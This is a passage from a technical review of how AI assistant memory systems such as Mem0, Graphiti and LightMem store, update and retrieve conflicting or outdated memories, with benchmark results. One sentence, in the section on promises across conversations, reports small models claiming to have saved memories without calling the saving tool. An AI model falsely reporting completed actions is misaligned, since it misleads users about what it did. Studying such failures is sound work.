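Mem0 2.0.11 only adds memories. It split many of the 329 statements into parts, producing 857 memories, and returned both sides of a contradiction almost as often as plain cosine search did. The older version of Mem0 has a language model decide whether a new statement should update or delete a stored one. It made 149 updates and 31 deletions, yet still returned both sides for 59.3% of questions. When Qwen2.5 made the decisions, an update often changed the record of where a memory came from but not its outdated text. GLM-4.6 did rewrite the text, and the rate fell to 2.7% after Murshed replaced a prompt that had led the model to skip statements about anyone but the user.

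Graphiti keeps outdated facts but marks them as invalid. The marking worked well, with 157 marks for the 179 replacements in the data. But Graphiti's default search doesn't use the marks, so it returned both versions for 94.7% of questions. When Murshed placed the facts not marked invalid ahead of the others, the rate fell to 12.0% without any change to the store. The library has a filter for valid facts, but it is off by default.

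With Qwen2.5, LangMem mostly overwrote old values, but with GLM-4.6 it merged a person's history into one long memory, such as a list of a motorcycle racer's teams with the years spent at each. A context like that contains both values but hardly a contradiction, since the years show which value is current. The answers still got worse, but not because they were outdated. GLM-4.6 had also written about events after 2020, apparently from its training, and 36.7% of answers gave neither the current value nor a superseded one.

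ERASE retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. Its low rates came partly from deleting too much. With Qwen2.5, retrieval returned no version of the fact for 13.3% of questions, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't concern. With GLM-4.6, this happened for only 1.3%.

These are rough figures from 150 facts and specific software versions, but sampling error can't explain a range from 6% to 95%. The range shows that how often both sides of a contradiction are retrieved depends at least as much on how a system writes and filters its memories as on similarity search.

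### What the outdated memory does to the answer

Date sorting put the current value first in far more cases but often made the final answer worse. Given the top five memories from plain cosine search, Qwen2.5 answered 55.8% of the 468 questions correctly, compared with 32.9% after date sorting. GLM-4.6 improved slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%.

To isolate the cause, Murshed compared two systems that return the same first memory for all 468 questions. Both match the name in the question to a list of known names and then rank that person's statements by date. One keeps every statement, and it returned both versions of a fact in the top five for 99.8% of questions. The other merges the versions as they arrive, and it never returned both in the top five. The table's dated columns give results with the year added to each memory in the context.

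| System | Qwen2.5, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every version | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Keeps one version | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Since the first memory was always the same, the drop from 98.3% to 32.7% must come from the other four. What the models already knew about the people involved can't explain the drop, because without any memories Qwen2.5 answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%.

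Showing the dates closed the gap for Qwen2.5 and nearly closed it for GLM-4.6. This fix takes very little effort, and its success means that the 32.7% is not a general result of having both versions in the context. But it requires a store that returns reliable dates, and neither version of Mem0 returns the date from which a fact was valid.

The order of the memories strongly affected the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen2.5. Murshed also tested contexts with only one current and one outdated statement from the benchmark, without dates. Qwen2.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the current statement came last and 31.4% when it came first. It seems to have mostly used the last statement. Memory systems usually list the best match first, so sorting by date puts the current value first, where Qwen2.5 was least likely to use it. Reversing the list after date sorting raised its accuracy from 32.9%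 to 70.3%. Order made much less difference to GLM-4.6, which scored 63.7% and 59.2% in the two-statement contexts.

Neither model often addressed the conflict openly. In the comparison of the two systems, the outdated memories lowered Qwen2.5's score by about 66 percentage points. Nearly all of this drop came from answers that gave only an old value. The share of answers that named both values rose by only 1.9 points, compared with 11.1 points for GLM-4.6. However, Murshed limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room to point out a contradiction.

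### When the retriever misses the update

SAGE stores memories as a graph that links people, events and the texts that mention them, and a trained model ranks the memories by following these links. Wang and colleagues audited early runs of the system to find what caused its wrong answers. Part of the audit used HaluMem, a benchmark with 30,073 rounds of dialogue from 20 fictional users.

HaluMem contributed 43 questions about facts that had changed, and SAGE got 39 of them wrong. In 36 of these cases, the store contained all the memories needed for the answer, but at least one of them was not in the top ten results. An outdated value was detectable in only 6 of the 43 contexts. Based on what the audit could detect, the old and new versions of a fact appeared together in at most 14% of cases.

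One question is about a user's latest health status in December 2035. The store had a memory of his health going from "Excellent" to "Poor", but SAGE retrieved an older memory of it going from "Good" to "Excellent", along with records about other people. The model answered "Highly Positive". As the conjecture predicts, SAGE didn't retrieve the two memories together, and nothing in the context suggested that the older one was out of date.

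In the audit, SAGE kept conflicting memories apart mainly by failing to find them. Across all 763 HaluMem questions, only 21.8% had even one of the needed memories in the top ten, and only 6.4% had all of them. A retriever that misses most of the needed memories will also miss most contradictions, but it will be nearly useless as a memory. Wang and colleagues later used SAGE for retrieval in three other memory systems, which correctly answered between 70.5% and 86.0% of the update questions in LongMemEval. The audit therefore describes a much weaker setup than the one they ended up with.

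In the audit, SAGE did somewhat better on LongMemEval, answering 5 of 18 update questions correctly. Of the 13 errors, 7 occurred because a needed conversation did not rank in the top ten, 4 because no short chain of links led to a needed conversation, and 2 even though all the evidence was in the context. In one case, a user first mentioned having finished three issues of *National Geographic* and later mentioned finishing the fifth. SAGE ranked the older conversation first and did not return the newer one, so the model answered three. In another, the number of stars needed for gold status at Starbucks changed from 125 to 120. SAGE returned both figures and ranked the newer one higher, but the model still answered 125.

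### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the difference probably comes from what counts as one memory. In StaleBench, a memory is one sentence about one fact, so two versions of the fact are nearly identical texts. In the LongMemEval audit, a memory is a whole conversation. Two conversations that each mention *National Geographic* once may otherwise be about different things, so there may be little reason for them to rank together.

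#### Names and wording

The basic version of StaleBench repeats the full name in every sentence. The table shows how often both sides of a contradiction reached the top five when later sentences used a short name instead, and when the memory store was much larger.

| Store | Cosine | Cosine with recency |
|---|---|---|
| 995 statements, full names | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| 995 statements, short names | 88.2% | 40.4% |
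| 15,809 statements, full names | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| 15,809 statements, short names | 68.1% | 57.9% |

Short names had only a moderate effect on cosine search in the small store. The current version was missing from the top five for 10.9% of questions, while it came back without an outdated version for only 0.9%. This is because the first statement of a fact always uses the full name and later statements use the short one. The question also uses the full name, so it matches the oldest version best. People do something similar when they introduce "my sister Hannah" once and call her Hannah afterwards. So when similarity search retrieves only one side of a contradiction, it may well be the outdated one, as in the *National Geographic* case.

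Recency weighting had a much larger effect, and the 40.4% is the best support for the conjecture in Murshed's results. But recency weighting is supposed to return the current version alone, and it did so for only 24.6% of questions. For another 35.0%, the current version was missing. The first memory in the list was about a different fact for 38.2% of questions, because recent statements about other people had moved up. Murshed retuned the weight for each kind of store, so the rates in the right-hand column reflect different weights as well as different stores.

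#### Store size and unrelated memories

More unrelated memories should make it easier for something to rank between the two versions. Tao and colleagues found that removing distracting material improved retrieval and ranking. In StaleBench, however, the effect was small when the statements used full names. Murshed added 6,083 statements that no question asks about, bringing the total to 7,078, and cosine similarity still put the current value first for 46.2% of questions, compared with 46.4% before. Murshed gives no contamination rate for this store, but sorting the leading matches by date put the current value first for 90.2% of questions, so the current version must have been among those matches at least that often. With short names, date sorting put the current value first for only 59.0% of questions in the larger store, down from 73.7%.

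The store of 15,809 statements is the closest StaleBench comes to a test at scale, and the top five still included both current and outdated values for 83.7% of questions with full names. Besides being larger, this store mostly contains facts that can have several correct values at once, as when someone has two employers. This makes a top five with only current values, or only outdated ones, more likely even if retrieval works well. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 97.4% comes from size alone.

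#### How many memories fit

The size limit matters less when the two versions are nearly identical than when they rank further apart. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a history of 455 statements, BM25 retrieved both versions at every limit tested, from about 4 statements to about 34. By contrast, *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) found that when updates were not handled, 70.3% of contexts contained a superseded value, usually beside the current one, but this fell to 44.6% under a different character limit. Retrieving more memories does not guarantee finding both versions either, since SAGE returned ten and still missed most of the evidence.

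#### Whether anyone asks about the contested fact

The most important condition is that every question in these tests asks about the fact that changed. A question about Sagan's team is the request most likely to retrieve both teams recorded for him. If someone asks for a training plan or a birthday message, the system may retrieve neither, and the contradiction stays in the store.

Less direct requests retrieve both sides of a contradiction less often. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, a memory system that returned twenty memories, retrieved both old and new evidence for 71.0% of questions that asked about the old belief, but for only 52.2% of requests that mentioned neither the old belief nor the new one. Tao and colleagues found that indirect wording generally made retrieval worse.

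The StaleBench rates therefore measure how often two versions are retrieved together when the request is about them, not how often this happens across ordinary conversations. The second rate can be much lower. Suppose an assistant has two home addresses for a user, 2% of her requests concern where she lives, and 97% of those requests retrieve both addresses. The addresses then appear together in only 1.9% of contexts. But if the requests are independent of each other, the chance that 200 requests never retrieve both addresses is 0.981 to the power of 200, or about 2%. Even if only half of the relevant requests retrieved both, the chance would be about 13%.

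For direct conflicts, the conjecture holds in most contexts but probably not over the long run. The system doesn't retrieve the two addresses together when no address is needed, but it tends to retrieve both when one is, unless it has removed or filtered out one of them. A conflict about something the user never brings up again could stay hidden indefinitely, though it would do little harm.

### No rates from real users

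No published study seems to have used logs from AI assistant users to measure how often conflicting memories are retrieved together. StaleBench consists of template sentences about public figures and contains no text written by users. Its questions cover only facts that changed, and Murshed warns against using it to estimate how common the problem is. Deng and Sinchaisri built their test so that 80% of the facts change at least once, which is surely a larger share than in most people's lives.

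A company that runs an assistant could measure the rate by recording which memories the assistant retrieves for each request and counting how often both members of a conflicting pair appear. Finding the pairs would be the difficult part, since similarity scores don't distinguish contradictions from duplicates. The company would also need to record what each request was about, because a low rate could mean either that retrieval separates conflicting memories or that users seldom ask about the facts they concern.

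## Conflicts that retrieval does keep apart

Retrieval can separate two conflicting memories when the request resembles one but not the other. This is most likely when it takes some inference to see the conflict. By contrast, two addresses for the same person usually reach the context together, because a request that resembles one also resembles the other.

### The cyclist with a broken leg

If the cyclist with the broken leg from Chao and colleagues' example asks for a commute plan, retrieval easily finds the cycling note. But it ranks the injury note below notes about her office, her train pass and the traffic, which are all closer to the request.

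The midpoint formula gives a rough idea of the gap. Suppose the request scores 0.80 with the cycling note. A typical direct contradiction of that note, with a similarity of 0.81 to it, would score about 0.65 with the request. If the injury note's similarity to the cycling note is only 0.477, the figure for unrelated facts in the MemStrata sample, the injury note would score about 0.38, just below the cutoff of 0.4 in *CALMem*. A good embedding model has probably learned some connection between legs and bicycles, so the real score may be a little higher.

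In this case, retrieval misses the note about the user's leg injury, so the assistant plans a bicycle route for someone on crutches. Retrieval would probably return both notes if she asked how to get to work with her leg in a cast, but then she would have told the assistant about the injury herself.

Several benchmarks deliberately use related statements that have little in common on the surface. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether an assistant respects an earlier constraint when the later request is about something else. *TriggerBench* (2026) is a similar test, and in three of its categories the constraint was about as far from the later request as from unrelated parts of the conversation. The 2,500 histories in *Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation* (2025) include personal details that conflict with earlier ones but look little like them. Standard retrieval methods handled these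 poorly unless they fetched too much text.

These tests show that similarity search can miss a relevant memory, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The effect may also be modest when cases aren't chosen to produce it. *PRAGMA* (2026) found that retrieval tends to get worse as the request has less in common with the evidence, but the association was weak (about −0.2).

One proposed remedy, *T-Mem* (2026), stores each memory with cues for situations where it might matter. The injury note could then have a cue about travel plans that would match a request for a commute plan.

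### What the STALE benchmark tested

Chao and colleagues built STALE to test conflicts that the user never states. Half of its 400 scenarios are implied updates, like the user who sets up utilities in Portland after living in Seattle, and the other half are propagated conflicts, like the broken leg.

Language models wrote the pairs of statements, starting from a list of 104 everyday attributes such as bedtime, pets and commute. Under the instructions for propagated conflicts, the later statement could not mention the old attribute, anything else from the earlier statement, or the link between the two. In one example, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds that the dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. A researcher reviewed every scenario. The researchers then placed each pair in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, with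 filler they had screened for anything related to the conflict.

Each scenario has three questions. A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. A false-premise question assumes the old belief is true, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan. A natural request, such as asking for a commute plan, mentions neither statement, but the correct answer depends on the newer one. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

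The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

| System | Direct question, implied update | Direct question, propagated conflict | False premise, implied update | False premise, propagated conflict | Natural request, implied update | Natural request, propagated conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
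| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |

Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system, but the first four rows don't support the conjecture because those models received the history directly, without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's history was shortened to fit but still included both statements. So the drop from 92% to 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro must come from the difficulty of connecting the statements, not from retrieval keeping them apart. These models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

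Chao and colleagues looked for the connection inside two Qwen models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. While processing the question, the models drew much more on both relevant conversations than on neighbouring ones. But while processing the newer conversation, they drew on the older one hardly more than on its neighbours. This doesn't establish how the models reach their answers, but it suggests that they had not reconciled the two statements before processing the question.

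Of the five existing memory systems, only LightMem clearly improved on GPT-4o-mini alone, with 17.8% correct overall compared with 8.7%. CUPMEM, a prototype from the same researchers that checks which old memories a new one affects, reached 68.0%.

### How often LightMem retrieved both memories

Chao and colleagues also recorded which memories LightMem retrieved for each question. It returned twenty at a time.

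| Kind of question | Newer evidence retrieved | Both retrieved | Older evidence ranked first | Wrong answer despite newer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 70.8% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Natural request | 67.8% | 52.2% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Even in a test designed around hidden conflicts, LightMem only partly separated the conflicting memories. When it found the newer evidence, it also found the older evidence in 92% of cases for direct questions and 77% for natural requests. For direct questions, the missing memory was usually the newer one. LightMem missed the newer evidence 22.5% of the time, but returned it without the older evidence only 6.5% of the time.

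The conjecture depends most on the rate for propagated conflicts, which Chao and colleagues don't report separately, but the averages set a minimum for it. The two kinds of conflict are equally common, so even if LightMem retrieved both sides of every implied update, it must have retrieved both sides of at least 42% of the propagated conflicts for direct questions. For natural requests, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 4%, which is too low to show whether LightMem often retrieves both sides.

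Twenty memories is also a generous limit. In one scenario, an old memory records that a user sealed her windows against coastal damp. Later memories suggest she lives in a desert, since they mention her sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering of her agaves. When she asked what to prioritise around the house in the current climate, the note about damp ranked first and the best evidence of the desert ranked fourth. The model had both in its context and still recommended sealing the windows. With the same ranking and a limit of three, the default in Google's Memory Bank, no evidence of the desert would have been retrieved.

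Retrieval can also separate an old memory from a newer one that only implies the update. One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. For a question that falsely assumed the user still lived in Seattle, retrieval ranked a Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth. For the natural request, none of the top twenty memories contained evidence of Austin.

Real conversations could separate such pairs more or less often than STALE does. People often supply connecting words that STALE removes, as in "I can't cycle until my leg heals", and these could help retrieve both memories. But STALE's filler comes from another dataset, not from the same fictional user, so it probably contains fewer notes on the same subject that could push one memory of the pair out of the results.

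LightMem could also have compared the two pieces of evidence earlier, when it saved the newer one. The three most similar entries it recalled included the older evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those older entries as needing an update.

### Updates mentioned in passing

Retrieval can also separate two values for the same attribute if the user states one plainly and mentions the other in passing. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a runner who tells an assistant that her best time over five kilometres is 27:12. Months later, she mentions a new best of 25:50 in passing. If she then asks for her best time, the old message is a close match, but the newer one may rank much lower because its embedding also has to represent everything else in the message. The *National Geographic* case, in which SAGE found only the older of two conversations, may have the same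 explanation.

The example is plausible, but Qin and Lu don't report how often this kind of wording splits a pair. They do report how often systems gave outdated answers to 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts. With about 48 conversations in the history, a baseline based on the memory system MemoryOS gave the old value for 19.4% of superseded facts. With only the relevant conversations, usually about two, the rate was 22.6%. The baseline fetches up to five conversations, so it should have retrieved both in the shorter history, and most of those errors probably arose when the model read them. In *MemConflict*, performance fell as the conflicting sessions got further apart.

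An update mentioned only in passing may never be stored, which leaves no conflicting pair for retrieval to separate. When Qin and Lu's own system answered only from facts that a small model had extracted from the conversations, 33.3% of its answers about superseded facts were outdated. They attribute this to passing updates that the small model missed. A larger model lowered the rate to 20.4%.

Another test used plainly stated updates, with quite different results. A household object changed location up to eight times while four other objects also moved. Even when the target object moved eight times, the ten retrieved memories included nearly all its moves. The number of revisions alone doesn't seem to keep a conflict out of the context.

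### Memories that clash only as a set

Three memories can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose an assistant has notes that a user takes home $3,000 a month, pays $1,900 in rent and has committed to saving $1,300 a month. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, because the rent and savings add up to $3,200. A request about her savings plan may well retrieve her income and savings target but not her rent, which is in a note about her flat.

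*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that for any number N of at least three, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 facts that can't all be true together, even though any two of them are compatible. The facts concern N items and only N − 1 possible labels. For each pair of items, one fact states that the two have different labels. The facts can't all be true because there aren't enough labels to give every item a different one.

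For instance, a user asks for help scheduling visits from four relatives, each of whom will come on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Six notes, one for each pair of relatives, record that the two can't come on the same day. Four people can't each have a separate day when there are only three, so the notes are inconsistent. But if any one note is missing, the schedule works because the two people it concerns can share a day. An assistant that retrieves only five memories therefore can't detect the contradiction, however well it ranks them. Comparing the notes two at a time wouldn't reveal it either.

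Geometry also limits which memories can be retrieved together. If four embeddings in two dimensions point north, east, south and west, some request will return north and east as its top two, but no request can return north and south, because moving towards one means moving away from the other. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the number of dimensions always limits how many different top-k sets a search can return. They also built a dataset of simple requests on which the leading embedding models of the time failed.

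Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and allow far more combinations than the compass example, but a store of 1,000 memories contains about 166 million possible sets of three. The theorem doesn't imply that conflicting sets are especially likely to be unreachable. It shows that this kind of separation is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

Yang and colleagues made the closest measurement, using conflicts that typically involve six to eight memories, none of which reveals the conflict on its own. In one, a retired accountant logs every expense for three weeks before giving up, then quits a second attempt after two weeks and a third after ten days. An assistant that saw only the latest attempt might recommend setting up detailed budgets. It would need to see all three to recognize that this approach keeps failing, and sooner each time.

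Yang and colleagues had four memory systems process such histories and checked whether the returned memories showed the complete conflict. Letta's did in 91.7% of cases, Mem0's in 69.1%, A-mem's in 47.0% and MemOS's in 46.2%. So a conflict can involve many memories and still usually reach the context whole. Yang and colleagues blame the losses mainly on extraction, since the systems often kept the topic but dropped the time, situation or source that made the memories conflict. Retrieval itself therefore probably hides a smaller share of these conflicts than the figures suggest.

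### Separate memories for projects and agents

A memory system can also keep conflicting memories apart by design. *ChatGPT release notes* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of project-only memory, introduced in August 2025. A conversation in such a project can draw on other conversations in the same project but not on memories saved outside it. Conversations outside the project cannot draw on anything from it.

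Suppose a user plans her move to Leeds in one of these projects, while her saved memories still contain her old address. The two addresses might have a similarity of 0.95, but no request can retrieve both unless she repeats one of them on the other side of the partition. A larger size limit or a better embedding model would not change this.

The separation is also useful. Willison had asked for it because he wanted to control which older conversations the assistant considers, and a user may have good reasons to keep a client's affairs out of her private chats. But the software separates memories only by where they came from, so a change of address mentioned in a project stays there even though it applies elsewhere.

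Giving each of several agents its own memory would also keep conflicting memories apart. In the due-diligence test described earlier, teams flagged only 10.0% of the conflicts when different workers had read the two figures. But that test involved files within one task, and there seem to be no published data on how often agents with separate long-term memories hold conflicting ones.

### Promises made in different conversations

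Relevance-based retrieval may well separate an assistant's conflicting commitments, because promises about unrelated things can still conflict. Suppose that on Monday a user asks her assistant to arrange a sofa delivery. It books Friday morning and promises the shop that she will be home to sign for it. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, she asks for flights to Lisbon, leaving Thursday and returning Sunday.

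The second request resembles memories about her favourite airline, her seat preference and her last trip. It has little in common with the note about the sofa, and doesn't contain the word "Friday". To find the conflict, the assistant would have to retrieve the sofa note, work out that Friday falls during the trip, and know that she can't sign for the delivery while she's in Lisbon. If it retrieves only the travel notes, it books flights that conflict with the delivery it already arranged.

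A calendar would make this conflict easy to find because it looks up entries by date. Checking Thursday to Sunday would return the sofa delivery, even though it has little to do with flights. But this works only if the assistant enters its commitments in the calendar and checks it before making new ones.

The first promise may also be missing from the store. Tang and colleagues gave their four small models a tool for saving memories, and in 10.4% of replies the models claimed to have saved something without having called the tool. They didn't call it for 8.6% of the promises that required it. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such false claims in its 5,860 replies.

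These tests cover single replies, so they can't show whether an assistant's promises in separate conversations conflict. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer. It treats a model's answers to a series of related questions as commitments, and counts a contradiction when a new answer can't be true alongside all the earlier ones. Its method also tracks these commitments and makes small repairs when a new one conflicts with them. But the questions share one set of stated premises, whereas an assistant with long-term memory may no longer have the earlier conversation in its context.

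There is a strong argument that retrieval keeps an assistant's conflicting promises or positions apart, but little evidence for it. No published study seems to measure how often assistants contradict their own promises or positions across sessions.

### Rare meetings over many requests

The earlier calculation for two addresses also works for conflicting memories that are retrieved together less often. Suppose that 1% of a user's requests concern the subject of the conflict, and that all requests are independent. The table shows how long it would take for both memories to be retrieved together at different rates of co-retrieval. The 97% rate is close to the StaleBench result for cosine similarity, the 52.2% rate is LightMem's for natural requests, and the 5% rate is invented to represent a well-hidden conflict.

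| Co-retrieval when the matter comes up | Average wait | Chance of at least one meeting in 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 103 requests | 99% |
| 52.2% | 192 requests | 93% |
| 5% | 2,000 requests | 22% |

The chance that two conflicting memories are retrieved together at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.01r)ⁿ, where r is the rate of co-retrieval and n is the number of requests. Someone who makes ten requests a day reaches 500 in less than two months. Even the memories in the well-hidden conflict would be retrieved together after about 200 days on average.

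Assuming that requests are independent probably makes these chances too high. If the user always asks for a commute plan in much the same words, the search will keep returning much the same memories. LightMem's 52.2% could mean that every conflicting pair is retrieved together about half the time, or that about half of the pairs always are and the rest never are. In the second case, the chance of retrieving both memories together would stay near 52% no matter how many requests the user made. STALE has only one natural request per scenario, so its results can't show which is the case.

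Some conflicts also have a deadline. The assistant has to retrieve the sofa and flight arrangements together before Thursday for it to help. If the user makes 20 requests before then, each with a 1% chance of raising the matter, and such requests retrieve both memories 97% of the time, the chance that the assistant sees both arrangements in time is only about 18%.

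## How conflicts are handled when a memory is written

The assistant could have caught the clash between the sofa delivery and the flights when it saved the Lisbon trip, by checking the trip against existing memories, finding the delivery on Friday and raising the problem immediately. Write-time reconciliation means comparing a new memory with stored ones when saving it, and updating or retiring any that the new memory contradicts. If this worked perfectly, the store would contain no conflicting pairs for retrieval to separate.

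### Similarity search also limits the writer

Comparing each new memory with thousands of old ones would be too slow and expensive, so many systems use similarity search here too. The software uses the new memory as the query and compares it only with the few old memories that the search returns. Retrieval can therefore keep a conflicting pair apart both when the software saves the second memory and at each later request.

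Direct conflicts should be easier to find when a memory is written than when it is retrieved, because the search compares two statements about the same thing instead of a statement and a loosely related request. Murshed tested this by giving GLM-4.6 each new statement along with the four nearest stored ones and asking which of them, if any, described the same fact. If the fact was already in the store, it was among the four 97.0% of the time, or 86.1% when later statements used short names. But the model often failed to link the two statements, leaving 27.6% of facts scattered over several entries when statements used full names and 52.4% when later ones used short names. Most of these failures came from the model's judgement, since it usually had the right candidate in its context. A better prompt or a stronger model might do much better.

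Propagated conflicts are harder to find. For example, the nearest neighbours of a note about a basketball injury are probably about sport and health, not commuting. Finding the old memory isn't always enough. On STALE, LightMem often retrieved it but almost never identified it as needing an update.

Write-time reconciliation also can't happen until there is a new memory to write. *RegimeCouncil* (2026), a paper on choosing between conflicting memories, points out that facts often go out of date without anyone mentioning it. A user who gradually stops going to the gym, for example, may never say so. The paper adds that updates may have to wait for background processing. When Deng and Sinchaisri tested memory selections prepared just before the latest update to a fact, every selection contained the superseded value. Mem0's hosted service also saves memories in the background, but its extraction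 step typically takes about a second, so the delay there should usually be short.

### Mem0's choice between add, update and delete

The design that Mem0 published in 2025 calls a language model twice. The first call extracts facts from the conversation. The software then retrieves the nearest stored memories, and the second call decides whether to add the new fact, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing.

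Murshed tried two versions of the software on the two sentences about Peter Sagan's teams. Version 0.1.118 stored the first sentence and updated it when the second arrived, so only TotalEnergies remained in memory. Version 2.0.11 kept both sentences and ranked the outdated one first.

In the newer version, the code that takes in new messages does not call the old decision step. A developer can still change a memory through a separate function, but has to specify which memory to change.

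Mem0 made this change deliberately. *Platform*, a migration guide for Mem0's hosted service, explains that when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both locations so that the system can distinguish where she used to live from where she lives now. Mem0 also wants to preserve facts that look contradictory but are complementary. The guide for the open-source version adds that the model can now focus on understanding the message instead of comparing it with stored memories. Mem0's current documentation describes both versions as adding memories without overwriting or deleting any.

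The company has moved much of its conflict handling from writing to retrieval. According to the release notes in Mem0's *Platform* (2026), the hosted service gained a feature called Temporal Reasoning on May 13, 2026. It gives each memory a time and reranks memories when a request depends on what is current, past or upcoming. The hosted service also records some replacements by linking new memories to the older ones, which it keeps. According to NewReleases' *Mem0 Node SDK (v3.0.5)*, a copy of a release note, a developer who deletes a memory can choose to delete its predecessors as well, so that they don't resurface. Another option restricts searches to the latest memories.

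The open-source version still looks up similar memories when it saves a new one, according to *Mem0* (2026), an independent review of its code. It uses them to avoid duplicates and link related memories. The lookup can therefore find an old address when a new one is saved, but the software has no operation for retiring the old one.

Murshed estimated how much the earlier decision step achieved by keeping only the oldest retrieved memory about each person or organisation and having a model answer from it. Version 2.0.11 keeps old memories when facts change, so the oldest one is outdated, and the model answered only 0.7% of questions correctly. With version 0.1.118 it answered 35.3% correctly, because wherever the software had already replaced the outdated memories, the oldest one left was also the current one. By this estimate, the step fully cleaned up about a third of the facts when the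 small model Qwen2.5 made the decisions.

### Closing a link or editing its neighbours

Graphiti stores facts as links between entities, such as a "plays for" link from Peter Sagan to Bora-Hansgrohe. Each link has a validity interval, the period during which the fact holds. A language model extracts entities and links from each new statement, and if a new link contradicts an old one, the software gives the old one an end date. When Sagan changes teams, for example, the link to Bora-Hansgrohe gets an end date and the new link to TotalEnergies stays open. Graphiti keeps the old link, so it can still answer questions about Sagan's former team. Version 0.29.2, which Murshed tested, made about four model calls per statement.

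Graphiti's main difficulty when writing a memory is recognising that two names refer to the same entity. If "Ebrard" becomes a separate entity from "Marcelo Ebrard", a new post for one doesn't contradict an old post for the other. When Murshed shortened the names, Graphiti created 538 entities instead of 445 from the same facts and closed 137 links instead of 157. Even when Graphiti closes a link, its default search ignores the end date, as the StaleBench results showed, so a conflict it has already settled can still reach the context.

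Closing an outdated fact instead of overwriting it lets software reopen the fact if the change was a mistake, with little loss of accuracy. Murshed compared the two methods using the same rule to decide which statements concern the same fact. With a reliable rule, both put the current value first for 97.2% of questions, but closing kept 995 entries and overwriting kept 467. With an unreliable rule based on a similarity threshold, closing did slightly worse, at 82.1% compared with 85.9%, because a wrongly closed statement ranks below the one that replaced it.

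ERASE has a model keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest old entries before the software adds the new fact. In Murshed's reconstruction, Qwen2.5 kept an entry 1,395 times, rewrote one 88 times and deleted one 147 times. It made more edits (235) than there were replacements in the data (179), partly because it deleted unrelated facts.

ERASE can edit only what its search returns. GLM-4.6 made 135 deletions when statements used full names but only 79 when they used short ones. Searching with a new sentence about "Ebrard" often failed to return the older sentence about "Marcelo Ebrard", so the model had no chance to delete it. Retrieval can therefore keep conflicting memories apart, as the conjecture proposes, even before anyone asks a question.

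### Replacing a value by its key

Software can find the memory that a new fact replaces without similarity search or a model's judgement if each fact has a key, a label that identifies the subject and the attribute but not the value. The key for a meeting time might be (Alex Chen, standup time). When a new time arrives, the software looks up that key and retires the old time.

Deng and Sinchaisri built this into a system called Personal Fact Memory. The store treats each fact as active during an interval [a, b). When a fact with key κ arrives at time u, the software does two things:

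- it closes the active fact with that key, if there is one, by setting b = u;
- it opens the new fact with a = u and b = ∞.

Retrieval then searches only active facts. If a key has at most one active fact before an update, it has exactly one afterwards, so by induction it can never have two. But this guarantee covers only the store, so if the latest statement is a mistake, the mistake becomes the active value.

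The main test used five computer-generated histories. Each had 160 facts about people or projects, such as meeting times, rooms, deadlines and budgets. A fact changed up to four times, and 1,000 unrelated messages surrounded the relevant ones. The requests were unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at", and the memory had to supply the meeting's current time. Deng and Sinchaisri ran 1,200 requests on two stores that held identical facts, but one store ignored the keys.

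Using keys reduced the observed share of contexts containing a superseded value from 70.3% to zero, which puts the underlying rate with keys below about 0.5%. The share of contexts that contained the current value, but no old value or value belonging to a namesake, rose from 24.7% to 87.7%. The table below calls these clean contexts. Most of the remaining errors with keys came from confusing people who share a first name.

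The test revised 80% of the facts, which exaggerates the benefit of keys. When Deng and Sinchaisri recalculated the results for a store in which 70% of facts never change, the share of clean contexts rose to 60.3% without keys and stayed at 87.7% with them.

The search method hardly affected whether superseded values were returned. Keyword search, embeddings and a mixture of both returned none when they searched only the active facts, but returned one for 67% to 80% of requests when they searched everything. Having a small model pick out the current facts at reading time worked poorly. It lowered the share of contexts with a superseded value from 80.0% to 38.1%, but it discarded so many good memories that only 45.4% of contexts still contained the current value.

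### What a wrong key does

The 0% result depends on each revision getting the right key. If the new standup time gets a different key from the old one, both stay active (a missed merge). If a change of room gets the key for the meeting time, it retires a time that is still correct (a false merge). Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately added each kind of error.

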